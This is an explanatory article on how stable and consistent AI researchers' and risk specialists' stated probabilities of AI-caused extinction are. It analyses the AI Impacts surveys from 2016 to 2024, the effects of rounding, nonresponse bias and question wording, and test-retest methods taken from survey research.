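# Stability and consistency of experts' stated views on AI extinction risk

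## What it means for a view on extinction risk to be stable or consistent

AI researchers, people who study the dangers of AI, and executives at AI companies often state a probability that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. This figure is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in online forums, and it spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous scientists began to warn the public. Journalists now collect these numbers, campaigners quote them, and survey teams have asked thousands of researchers for theirs. How far these numbers can be relied on depends partly on whether the same person would give the same answer next year, to a differently worded question, or in front of a different audience.

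In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics later that year, gave two estimates of the existential threat from AI within a few sentences. Answering questions from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he put the threat at more than 50%. He added that he doesn't say so, because other people think the risk is lower, and that a plausible figure allowing for the opinions of everybody he knows is "sort of 10 to 20%".

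Based on his own reasoning, Hinton puts the risk above 50%, but he lowers his estimate to 10 to 20% because other people he knows disagree. He held both estimates at once without contradiction, but if two newspapers had printed them a year apart, readers would have thought he had dramatically changed his mind.

On the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Hinton's 50% would be called an independent impression and his 10 to 20% an all-things-considered view. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a comment by Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thought before factoring in everyone else's opinions, and Hal Finney then wrote a post about it. According to the EA Forum, Gregory Lewis later drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things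 considered". An independent impression can include arguments learned from other people. If a colleague shows Hinton an argument and he finds it convincing, it belongs in his independent impression. He has to leave out only the fact that the colleague believes the conclusion.

Someone deciding what to do should presumably act on an all-things-considered view. Someone trying to learn from a group is better off with independent impressions. Suppose ten researchers each shade their estimates towards the other nine. Their answers will bunch together, and an outsider may take the bunching for ten separate confirmations when much of it is deference. An all-things-considered view can also move without its owner having had a single new thought about AI, simply because colleagues changed their minds. (How far anyone ought to move towards other people's estimates is a separate problem, with its own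 rules for combining them.)

### What a p(doom) leaves open

Most people who give a p(doom) don't specify which of these two they mean. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development and keeps a public list of these estimates, warns that the people on the list also use different definitions and often give no time horizon. A complete estimate has to include the outcome, the period, any condition attached to it, and whether the speaker has deferred to others.

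"Doom" can mean that every human being dies, that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, or just that things go "really badly". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a threat existential if humanity could never recover its full potential from it, including permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They call disasters catastrophic if they affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. The most workable reading of p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and comparably severe loss of humanity's prospects or control. The word "stated" matters because what people say or sign may differ from what they believe.

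An expert's estimate can more than double depending on which outcome is being estimated. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from March 2023, lists Paul Christiano's estimate as 10 to 20%. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. About six weeks later, he published separate estimates for different outcomes: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those same ten years.

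A journalist could honestly report Paul Christiano's p(doom) as 20% or as 46%, because the two figures cover different outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down both. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths through takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, the same 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other ways of going wrong, such as a permanent dystopia.

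Estimates can also differ in the period they cover. Christiano's ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, so his figures can't be turned into a probability for 2100 without knowing when he expects that to happen. "By 2100" covers a shorter period every year, while "within the next hundred years" always covers the same length of time but starts and ends later. Two surveys with identical wording, conducted ten years apart, therefore cover somewhat different periods.

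An expert's view can seem inconsistent when the conditions on an estimate go unstated. Someone might give a 50% chance of extinction this century if anybody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and a 40% chance that somebody does. Their overall chance of extinction from superintelligence is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and both "50%" and "20%" are fair summaries of the same opinion. Christiano's 22% for takeover already allows for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent it. When pressed to assume no policy effort at all, he offered roughly 50%, then conceded that he wasn't sure what that assumption meant.

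### Stability, consistency, agreement

An expert's view is stable if they give the same answer to the same question at different times. For example, a researcher who put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 10% in both 2023 and 2025 has a stable view.

Consistency means the same person gives answers that fit together across wordings, formats and audiences. A researcher who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% on a survey form is consistent if she tells a parliamentary committee the same week that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding it, but not if she tells them 99%. When answers differ because of how a question is phrased rather than what it means, psychologists call this a framing effect.

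Experts agree when their answers are close together, as when twenty researchers all answer between 8% and 12%. Agreement is easy to confuse with stability because newspapers report both as "what experts think". But a field in which half the members say 1%, the other half say 50%, and nobody ever changes their answer is perfectly stable and deeply divided. The list on Astral Codex Ten runs from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, even though everyone on it takes the risk seriously. That is strong evidence of disagreement, even allowing for different definitions, but it doesn't show whether Aaronson would have said 2% a month later. Such a wide spread also puts the mean (the arithmetic average) far above the median (the middle answer), because a few very high answers raise the mean without changing the median.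 For example, five people who answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90% have a median of 5% and a mean of nearly 24%.

Forecasters should change their estimates when new evidence arrives, so stability is not good in itself. Someone whose estimate has not changed in ten years may have stopped thinking about the question. Changes in an estimate are worrying when nothing explains them.

Consistency has one part that leaves no room for judgement. Answers are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and two applications of those rules matter most for extinction:

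- P(extinction by 2100) cannot exceed P(extinction ever).
- P(extinction through loss of control of AI) cannot exceed P(extinction from AI by any route).

A person's estimates are consistent only if they give no outcome a higher probability than a broader outcome that includes it. Extinction by 2100, for example, can't be more likely than extinction at any time. Christiano's breakdown meets this condition, because his 11% for deaths through takeover is part of his 20% for deaths from all causes, and his 22% for takeover is part of his 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future. Someone who gave 10% to extinction through loss of control and 5% to extinction from AI of any kind would be inconsistent, whatever the evidence about AI.

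The rules also hold for a group's median and mean if everyone in the group answers both questions coherently. If different people answer the narrow and broad questions, the narrow median can be higher by chance, depending on who happened to answer which question. The wording becomes the better explanation only when the gap is large or the groups are.

A coherence test is also easy to pass. A person who answers every question about extinction with 0%, or with 100% every time, is perfectly coherent.

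### Telling a change of mind from noise

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% in spring and 20% in autumn. She may have read something that alarmed her, or she might have said 20% in spring too if asked on a different day. Social scientists have struggled for decades to tell these explanations apart, mostly in research on political attitudes. Their basic tool is the test-retest correlation, which measures how closely two sets of answers match when the same people are asked the same question twice, in a panel study. A correlation of 1 means that people's relative positions match perfectly, and 0 means that the two sets of answers are unrelated.

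In *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, Smith and Stephenson studied repeat interviews from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households. They explain that a person's two answers can differ because the true answer changed or because at least one answer was recorded wrongly. They call the absence of error "reliability" and the absence of change in the true answer "stability". A correlation of 0.6 between first and second answers therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether people's opinions changed or the survey measured firm opinions badly.

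The sociologist David Heise found a way to separate the two in 1969, by adding a third interview. Noise strikes every interview afresh, so it weakens the match between two sets of answers by the same amount whether the interviews are one year apart or two. Real change accumulates. If answers two years apart match much worse than answers one year apart, people have been changing their minds; if they match equally well, the mismatch is noise. Write r12 for the correlation between the first and second waves of interviews, and r23 and r13 for the other two pairs. Then:

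reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

stability from wave 1 to wave 2 = r13 / r23

In an invented example, a panel of researchers estimates extinction risk in three successive years. Their answers correlate at 0.6 between neighbouring years and at 0.5 between the first and third. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, so about 72% of the variation among the answers in any one year reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. Stability is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, which is the correlation between the researchers' true views in years one and two. The raw correlation of 0.6 therefore considerably understates how stable their views were.

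That third correlation determines how much of the mismatch is noise and how much is real change. If it had also been 0.6, stability would have been 1 and all the mismatch would have been noise, whereas at 0.36, reliability would have been 1 and all the mismatch would have been real change.

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, ran this calculation on General Social Survey interviews from 2006, 2008 and 2010. Median reliability was 0.92 for questions of fact and 0.66 for attitudes. About a third of the variation in a typical attitude question was therefore noise, even though the questions covered familiar subjects such as taxes and public institutions. Estimates of extinction risk may well be less reliable, because they are highly hypothetical and concern machines that nobody has yet built. Smith and Stephenson found that people repeated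 their answers most often on concrete issues in the news, with 92% of answers matching on questions about crime in 1972, compared with 76% on hypothetical questions about civil liberties for various groups.

Heise's method relies on strong assumptions. Errors in one wave must be unrelated to errors in the next, reliability must stay constant, and a person's earlier opinion may affect the latest one only through the opinion in between. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that small violations of the last assumption can badly bias the estimates, and that the estimates can be very imprecise, especially when opinions are changing fast. Long (2025) argues in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* that such assumptions may have made people's media habits look steadier than they are.

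Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10, when the maximum should be 1, for a question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. The formula divides by r13, the correlation between the first and third answers, so the estimate becomes very large when those answers are almost unrelated. Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the second and third interviews, which probably explains the result. A startling new AI model released between two waves could distort reliability estimates from a panel on extinction risk in the same way.

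A correlation also misses changes that everyone shares and errors that people repeat. It measures people's positions relative to one another, so if every researcher doubled her estimate between waves, the correlation would still be 1. And someone who always adjusts her answer towards what the listener wants to hear will look reliable as long as the listener stays the same.

One remedy is to ask people why their answers differ. Interviewers on the General Social Survey tried this in 1972 and 1973, reading respondents their earlier answer alongside the new one. By Smith and Stephenson's count, almost half of the mismatches came from changed circumstances or opinions, and about two-fifths from misunderstandings, guesses and recording errors. People's explanations can also be unreliable. A few respondents said that a fact had changed when it could not have, such as where they had lived at age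 16.

The political scientist Philip Converse proposed a bleak explanation for this noise in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one rather abstract question, whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. By Heise's logic, this pattern indicates that the changes in answers were noise rather than real changes of opinion. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm opinion throughout, while the rest had no settled opinion and answered more or less at random because an interviewer had asked.

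In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people have plenty of thoughts about an issue, many of them in conflict, and answer a survey question using whichever thoughts come to mind. A news story or the previous question in the survey can change which thoughts those are. The answers of even a knowledgeable person who cares about the subject can therefore vary, and a change of wording can push them in a predictable direction.

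Both accounts were about the general public, but AI researchers could fit either. A researcher who has spent a career on image recognition and first considers human extinction when a survey arrives by email may be much like Converse's coin-tossers. People who have thought about the risk for years should have steadier views. *Estimation of Reliability and Stability in Single-Indicator Multiple-Wave Models* offers some support for this. It analyzed a West German survey from 1984 and found that most of the attitude questions were more reliable among people with a strong interest in politics.

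Even people who have thought hard about extinction risk may not give stable answers. Christiano had thought about AI takeover far more than most people, yet he warned readers that his numbers change from day to day, usually without any new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure. Heise's method would class this variation as measurement error. Smith and Stephenson note that the method treats any change too brief to last from one interview to the next as error, even if each answer honestly reported what the person thought that day. For someone like Christiano, the practical remedy is to ask on several days, in several wordings, and see where the answers centre. For someone who answers at random, the same procedure would only produce a more precise average of guesses.

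## Repeated surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, it sent nearly the same questions to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Because a fresh group answers each time, a design called a repeated cross-section, the survey can track the field's estimates but not any one researcher's. It is still the closest thing to asking thousands of AI researchers for their extinction estimates on several different days, which nobody has done.

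AI Impacts invited authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences to its 2016 and 2022 surveys, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 replies. For the 2024 round, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and dropped those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

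| Round | Authors invited from | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 venues | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2 venues | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 6 venues | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

Researchers answered the 2024 survey in December of that year, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The newest figures in the series therefore predate all developments in AI in 2025 and 2026.

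### What the researchers answered

One question has been in the survey since 2016. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad" in the first round.

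In 2022 AI Impacts began asking about extinction directly. It asks some respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. A third version, added in 2023, sets a limit of 100 years. Each respondent sees only one version. Most of the figures below for the years up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

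| Question | Round | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | 2016 | 5% | – | at most half |
| | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% | at most half |
| | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 41% to 50% |
| | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | at least half |
| The same, through loss of control | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% | at least half |
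| | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% to 50% |
| Three extinction questions pooled | 2024 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

(Where the last column has words or a range, the median sets the limit. A median of 5%, for instance, means that no more than half the group answered 10% or higher.)

The medians alone suggest that researchers' estimates stayed at 5% for seven years and then doubled. The means for the general extinction question suggest a much more gradual rise, from 15.7% to 16.2% to 18.3%. For the "extremely bad" question, the mean fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023, while the median did not change.

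The evidence that average estimates held steady between 2022 and 2023 is also weaker than it looks. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, and their answers varied so much that the mean of 15.7% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The field's average could have risen or fallen by a few points over the following year without being detected.

### Why the median jumped from 5% to 10%

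People who estimate an extinction risk usually pick round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, a habit that statisticians call heaping. Every median in the table is either 5% or 10%, and the quartiles are round too. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the 2024 respondents answered 1% or less, and another quarter 25% or more.

Because answers heap on round numbers, the median can stay the same and then jump. Suppose 101 researchers answer a survey, 51 of them with 5% or less and 50 with 10% or more. The median is the 51st answer from the bottom, which is 5%. If one researcher changes her answer from 5% to 10% the following year, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises by about 0.05 percentage points. Her view may not have changed much either. If she rounds to the nearest commonly given number, a shift in her private estimate from 7%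 to 8% is enough to change her answer from 5% to 10%.

Something close to this seems to have happened in 2024. Grace and colleagues found that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 answered 10% or more, depending on which extinction question they saw. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control question, because its median was the only one to reach 10%. Pooling the three questions, weighted by their numbers of respondents, therefore puts the 2023 share between 44% and 48%. In 2024 it was 51%. That rise of three to seven points took the share past half, which moved the median from one heap of answers to the next.

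The same pooling gives a mean of about 16.6% for 2023 and 18.2% for 2024. If the answers were about as spread out in 2024 as in 2023, and AI Impacts used the three questions in similar proportions, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in thirty. So researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the increase was far less than a doubling.

Heaping can also hide a real change. In 2022, 48% of 559 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 10% or more. A year later, 38% of 2,704 respondents did. That drop is far too large to be due to sampling chance, yet the median was 5% both times because neither share reached 50%. Had the 2022 share been 51%, the median would have fallen from 10% to 5%, and newspapers could have reported that researchers' fears had halved.

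The same caution applies to other steady results in these surveys. Respondents also estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 20% for two years after HLMI and 80% for thirty years after. Grace and colleagues call the results on this topic remarkably stable. They may be, but 20% and 80% are popular round numbers, so the median can stay the same even if many respondents' views change.

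### The date moved much faster than the risk

While the risk figures barely changed, researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner. The aggregate forecast in 2016 was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Portfolio points out that the wait, measured from the year of each survey, shrank from 45 years to 18.

These dates come from an average of respondents' forecasts, not a median. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's three points, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 45% and 15%, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2047. If the third researcher then goes from 15% to 30%, the average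 for 2047 rises to 55% and the date moves earlier. A change in anyone's forecast can therefore move the date, whereas the median risk changes only when enough people move from one round number to the next.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, cautions that both fitting the curves and averaging them involve judgement calls. Small changes to AI Impacts' code and data cleaning later moved the 2022 result from 2059 to 2060. That change is much smaller than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift to earlier dates also appears when the 2023 answers are split by question format. Even in the format that produced later dates, the forecast was 34 years until HLMI, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

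Should anyone be surprised that the risk held still while the date came so much closer? The wording of the questions removes much of the puzzle. Anyone answering the "extremely bad" question has to assume that HLMI will exist, so the chance of it arriving has no bearing on the answer. The general extinction question has no deadline, and a catastrophe in 2045 counts the same as one in 2145. Only the 100-year version has a window for an earlier date to fall into, and most of the forecast was inside that window already. For a researcher who thinks catastrophe would come only from HLMI:

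P(catastrophe within 100 years) = P(HLMI in time to cause it) × P(catastrophe, given HLMI)

If a researcher puts the first factor at 80% and the second at 10%, her answer is 8%. If the news of 2023 then convinces her that HLMI is coming sooner and she raises the first factor to 90%, her answer becomes 9%. She may well round both answers to 10% on the survey form.

The date should matter more to someone who thinks the danger depends on how much time people have to prepare. Many respondents had reason to think this. In 2023, 57% of those asked said the alignment problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. If a hard problem is unsolved and the deadline moves 13 years closer, the chance of missing it should rise. Respondents may have seen good news that offset this, such as governments and companies starting to take safety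 seriously, or they may have answered the two questions separately, without considering what one implied for the other. The group figures are consistent with either explanation.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Because respondents' forecasts changed much more for machines doing everything than for machines doing particular tasks, the HLMI date is a poor guide to how fast a well-informed risk estimate should have moved.

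### Different people each time

The median estimate can stay the same however much individual researchers change theirs. Suppose 50 researchers put the risk at 1% and another 50 put it at 20%. Over the next year, the first 50 raise their estimates to 20% and the other 50 lower theirs to 1%. Every estimate has changed by a factor of twenty, but a new survey would give exactly the same result. In the terms used earlier, the group is stable even though none of its members are.

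Conversely, the group's answer can move without anyone changing their mind, because the group's membership has changed. AI is a young and fast-growing field, and in 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in their main area of AI, so more than half of that year's sample had not started in it when AI Impacts ran its first survey. Opinions also vary with background. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. If their share of the sample grew by ten percentage points, that alone would make the group's date about a year earlier.

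Grace and colleagues found that expanding the survey from two venues to six in 2023 made no notable difference to opinions. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. The effect of this is harder to check, but the survey may be losing the people who build the most advanced systems, and they might well answer differently from the university researchers who remain. Only a study that resurveys the same people can separate changes in opinion from changes in who is surveyed. Zhang and colleagues took this approach when they recontacted some of the 2016 respondents.

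### The researchers who didn't reply

In 2023, 15% of the researchers with a working email address took part, and in 2024 about 10% did. After the 2023 results made headlines, critics argued that the people who replied were probably more worried than those who didn't. Scientific American covered the complaint in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, one critic suggested writing to about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying them much more, perhaps $100 each, to raise the response rate.

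Paul Christiano replied by asking how large the bias could plausibly be. He took the roughly 40% of respondents who had put the risk at 10% or more, and considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones. The effect is easy to work out. If s is the share of worried people among those who replied, and worried people are k times as likely to reply, then:

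true share = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

If 40% of respondents are worried (s = 40%) and worried researchers are three times as likely as others to reply (k = 3), the true share of worried researchers is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.8), or about 18%. At the 2023 response rate, a third of the worried researchers would have replied, compared with about a ninth of the others. That difference is big but not absurd for a long survey about the future of AI.

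The survey's own data weakly suggest some bias of this kind. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. People who have thought a lot about a subject are presumably more willing to answer questions about it, which would push the results upwards.

In reply, Grace and colleagues point out that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts also responds to the complaint that only some respondents saw any given extinction question. Everyone who completed the survey answered one question on "extremely bad" outcomes and one on extinction, and all four wordings produced a median of 5% or 10%. AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher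 gives extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance, however the question is worded.

The first of these answers shows that AI Impacts ran its survey competently, but an ordinary response rate can still produce a biased sample. The second addresses a different problem, since the same self-selected people answered all four questions. AI Impacts' claim about the median researcher is rather fragile. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share would be slightly under half, and the median researcher would be below 5%. The more modest claim that many researchers put the chance at 5% or more holds up far better, since the share would still be 31% even if those researchers were three times as likely to reply.

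A bias that stays the same from round to round would distort the level of these estimates but would not make them rise, so a growing bias is a bigger problem for anyone studying stability. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the median for the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. If unworried researchers dropped out faster than worried ones, the rise might not reflect a change in views. By the formula above, the whole increase in the pooled share would disappear if the ratio k had grown by between 12% and 34%. However, the response rate also fell between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance went down, which is some evidence against this explanation.

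Other surveys can't easily settle the matter. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But the researchers were answering an open question about what worried them most. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

### Who counts as an expert

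AI researchers' estimates changed less over eight years of surveys than they differ from the estimates of people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees gave estimates and agreed to have them made public. They were leaders and prominent thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety community. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The corresponding figures for AI researchers in December 2024 were 10% and about 18%.

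The two groups answered slightly different questions. The summit question had a deadline of 2100, which should have lowered the estimates, but it did not limit the cause to AI, which should have raised them. The summit answers also came 14 months later. These differences are unlikely to explain a median two and a half times as high. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, an earlier forum post about a survey of people working on AI risk, had noticed a similar pattern. Three previous anonymous surveys, including the first AI Impacts round, had all produced notably lower estimates than that survey.

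The gap has two obvious explanations with opposite implications. People at the summit have spent years on the question, so they may know something that a specialist in computer vision does not. But people who think extinction is likely are also the ones who make a career of preventing it. Someone who looked into the subject in 2015, concluded that the risk was 0.1% and returned to ordinary research would not be at the summit. A high estimate is close to a requirement for attending, so the 25% can't count as independent confirmation that the risk is high. AI Impacts avoided this problem when choosing its sample, because it selected people for publishing on AI and not for their interest in its dangers, but people worried about the risk may have been more likely to reply.

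In a smaller poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, participants qualified by having published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints without peer review. This is a much looser standard than publication at one of six leading venues. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way for a result near 50%. Ten participants expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative. Participants chose only the outcome they thought most likely, so a researcher who gives extinction a 10% or even 40% chance could sincerely have chosen a good outcome.

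## Experiments with question wording and answer format

When a survey's results differ from the previous year's, the sample, the state of AI and the researchers' opinions may all have changed. In a wording experiment, the survey team avoids this problem by randomly splitting one sample and giving each group a different version of the question at the same time. The groups themselves differ only by chance, so if the gap between their answers is too large to be chance, the wording caused it.

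AI Impacts has run experiments with question wording in its surveys since 2016. Some changes made no difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed half the respondents to a question about the priority of AI safety research an extra example of such research, on bias in AI systems, and found no effect on the answers. Other changes moved a forecast by decades.

### Three versions of the extinction question

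The three extinction questions in these surveys describe the same outcome and differ by only a few words. The cause is "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control version. The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

| Version | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
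|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | at most half |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least half |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In both rounds, the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice the median answer to the general question. It should never be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the 2022 loss-of-control figure as "weirdly more" than the general one.

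Chance could reasonably explain the 4.8-point gap between the means in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version. Two groups of that size with identical views would differ by at least that much about one time in twenty. The 2023 groups were several times larger. If their answers were about as spread out as in 2022, chance would produce a gap of at least 3.2 points well under one time in a hundred. Since the same odd result appeared in both years, chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

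Respondents tend to give round numbers, which makes the difference between the two questions look bigger than it is. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more to the broader question, and 51% did to the narrower one. Because these shares fell on either side of half, the medians were 5% and 10%, although the means differed by only about a fifth. Rounding therefore explains why the median doubled, but not why the narrower question had the higher mean.

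That may have happened because the narrower question names a cause. People often judge an event more likely when the description includes how it would happen. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which one group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people. Another group gave higher estimates for an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned as many. Researchers can picture people losing control of their machines, as happens in films, more easily than they can picture "future AI advances."

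The 100-year version is a useful comparison because it narrows the question with a deadline but adds no scenario. Answers here were lower, as probability requires, with a mean of 14.4% instead of 16.2%, and 41% of respondents instead of 47% answering 10% or more. Taken at face value, the two means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century, which makes sense for a group that expects HLMI by 2047.

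Some respondents may also have misread the loss-of-control question by taking "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a fact to assume. They would then be estimating the chance of extinction if people can't control advanced AI, which can reasonably be higher than the overall chance. For example, a researcher who thinks people have a 50% chance of keeping control, and that extinction is 10% likely if they fail, would put the overall risk from this route at 5% but might answer 10%. AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answer, which should catch common misunderstandings but might miss one that affects a small minority. The published results aren't enough to tell whether this misreading or the vividness of the cause explains the responses.

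The gap between answers to the different versions of the question had narrowed by December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the general version's mean was 18.3%, almost identical to the mean of 18.2% for all three versions together. If half the respondents received the general version, as in 2023, the other two must have averaged about 18% between them. The general version's median has reached 10%, so the loss-of-control median can still be higher only if it has also risen.

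### Groups and individuals

Each researcher behind the 2022 and 2023 results saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave a pair of extinction estimates that broke the rules of probability. The results therefore don't show that AI researchers can't reason about probability. A researcher who wrote 10% for loss of control might have written 5% if she had received the general version. If she had seen both together, she would presumably have noticed the inconsistency and changed one of her answers.

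Unless the difference between the means is due to chance, the experiment shows that some researchers' answers depend on the wording, but it can't show how many. The means would differ by 3.2 points whether the loss-of-control wording raised every researcher's answer by 3.2 points relative to the general wording, or raised one in ten researchers' answers by 32 points and didn't affect the rest.

Some researchers contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents forecast when AI will reach a milestone by giving the probability that it will do so within ten years, twenty years and so on. The later probabilities can't be lower than the earlier ones, but in 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 respondents, about one in thirteen, because their probabilities fell over time. Some respondents' probabilities added up to 100, which suggests that they misunderstood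 the question and divided the total between periods. These were errors in filling out a form, but the same people also answered questions about extinction.

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered two questions about catastrophe, and the results don't fit together well. One was an extinction question, and the other was the older question that assumes HLMI and splits 100% among five outcomes, the worst of them "extremely bad". Three things seem reasonable to suppose:

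- AI is at least as likely to cause a catastrophe if HLMI exists as if it doesn't.
- Extinction is an extremely bad outcome.
- Permanent and severe disempowerment is an extremely bad outcome too.

If all three are true, the "extremely bad" question should get the higher answers. Its mean answer was 9%, against about 16.6% for the three extinction questions together. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to these questions as mostly consistent. The medians of 5% and 10% support that description, but the means show a much bigger gap.

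The answer format may be responsible. Someone who has no idea how likely extinction is can write 50% in a single box, but putting 50% on "extremely bad" leaves only 50% for the other four outcomes. Seeing the alternatives may also remind people how much else could happen. Respondents could also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", which had a mean of 18%, in which case there would be no contradiction. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can check how many respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a lower probability than extinction.

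In a 2021 survey published as *existential risk from ai survey results*, Rob Bensinger asked specialists in AI risk two questions about the chance that the future turns out drastically worse than it could have been. The first was about this happening because of too little technical research into AI safety, and the second was about it happening because AI systems fail to do what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 people who responded to both, the median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

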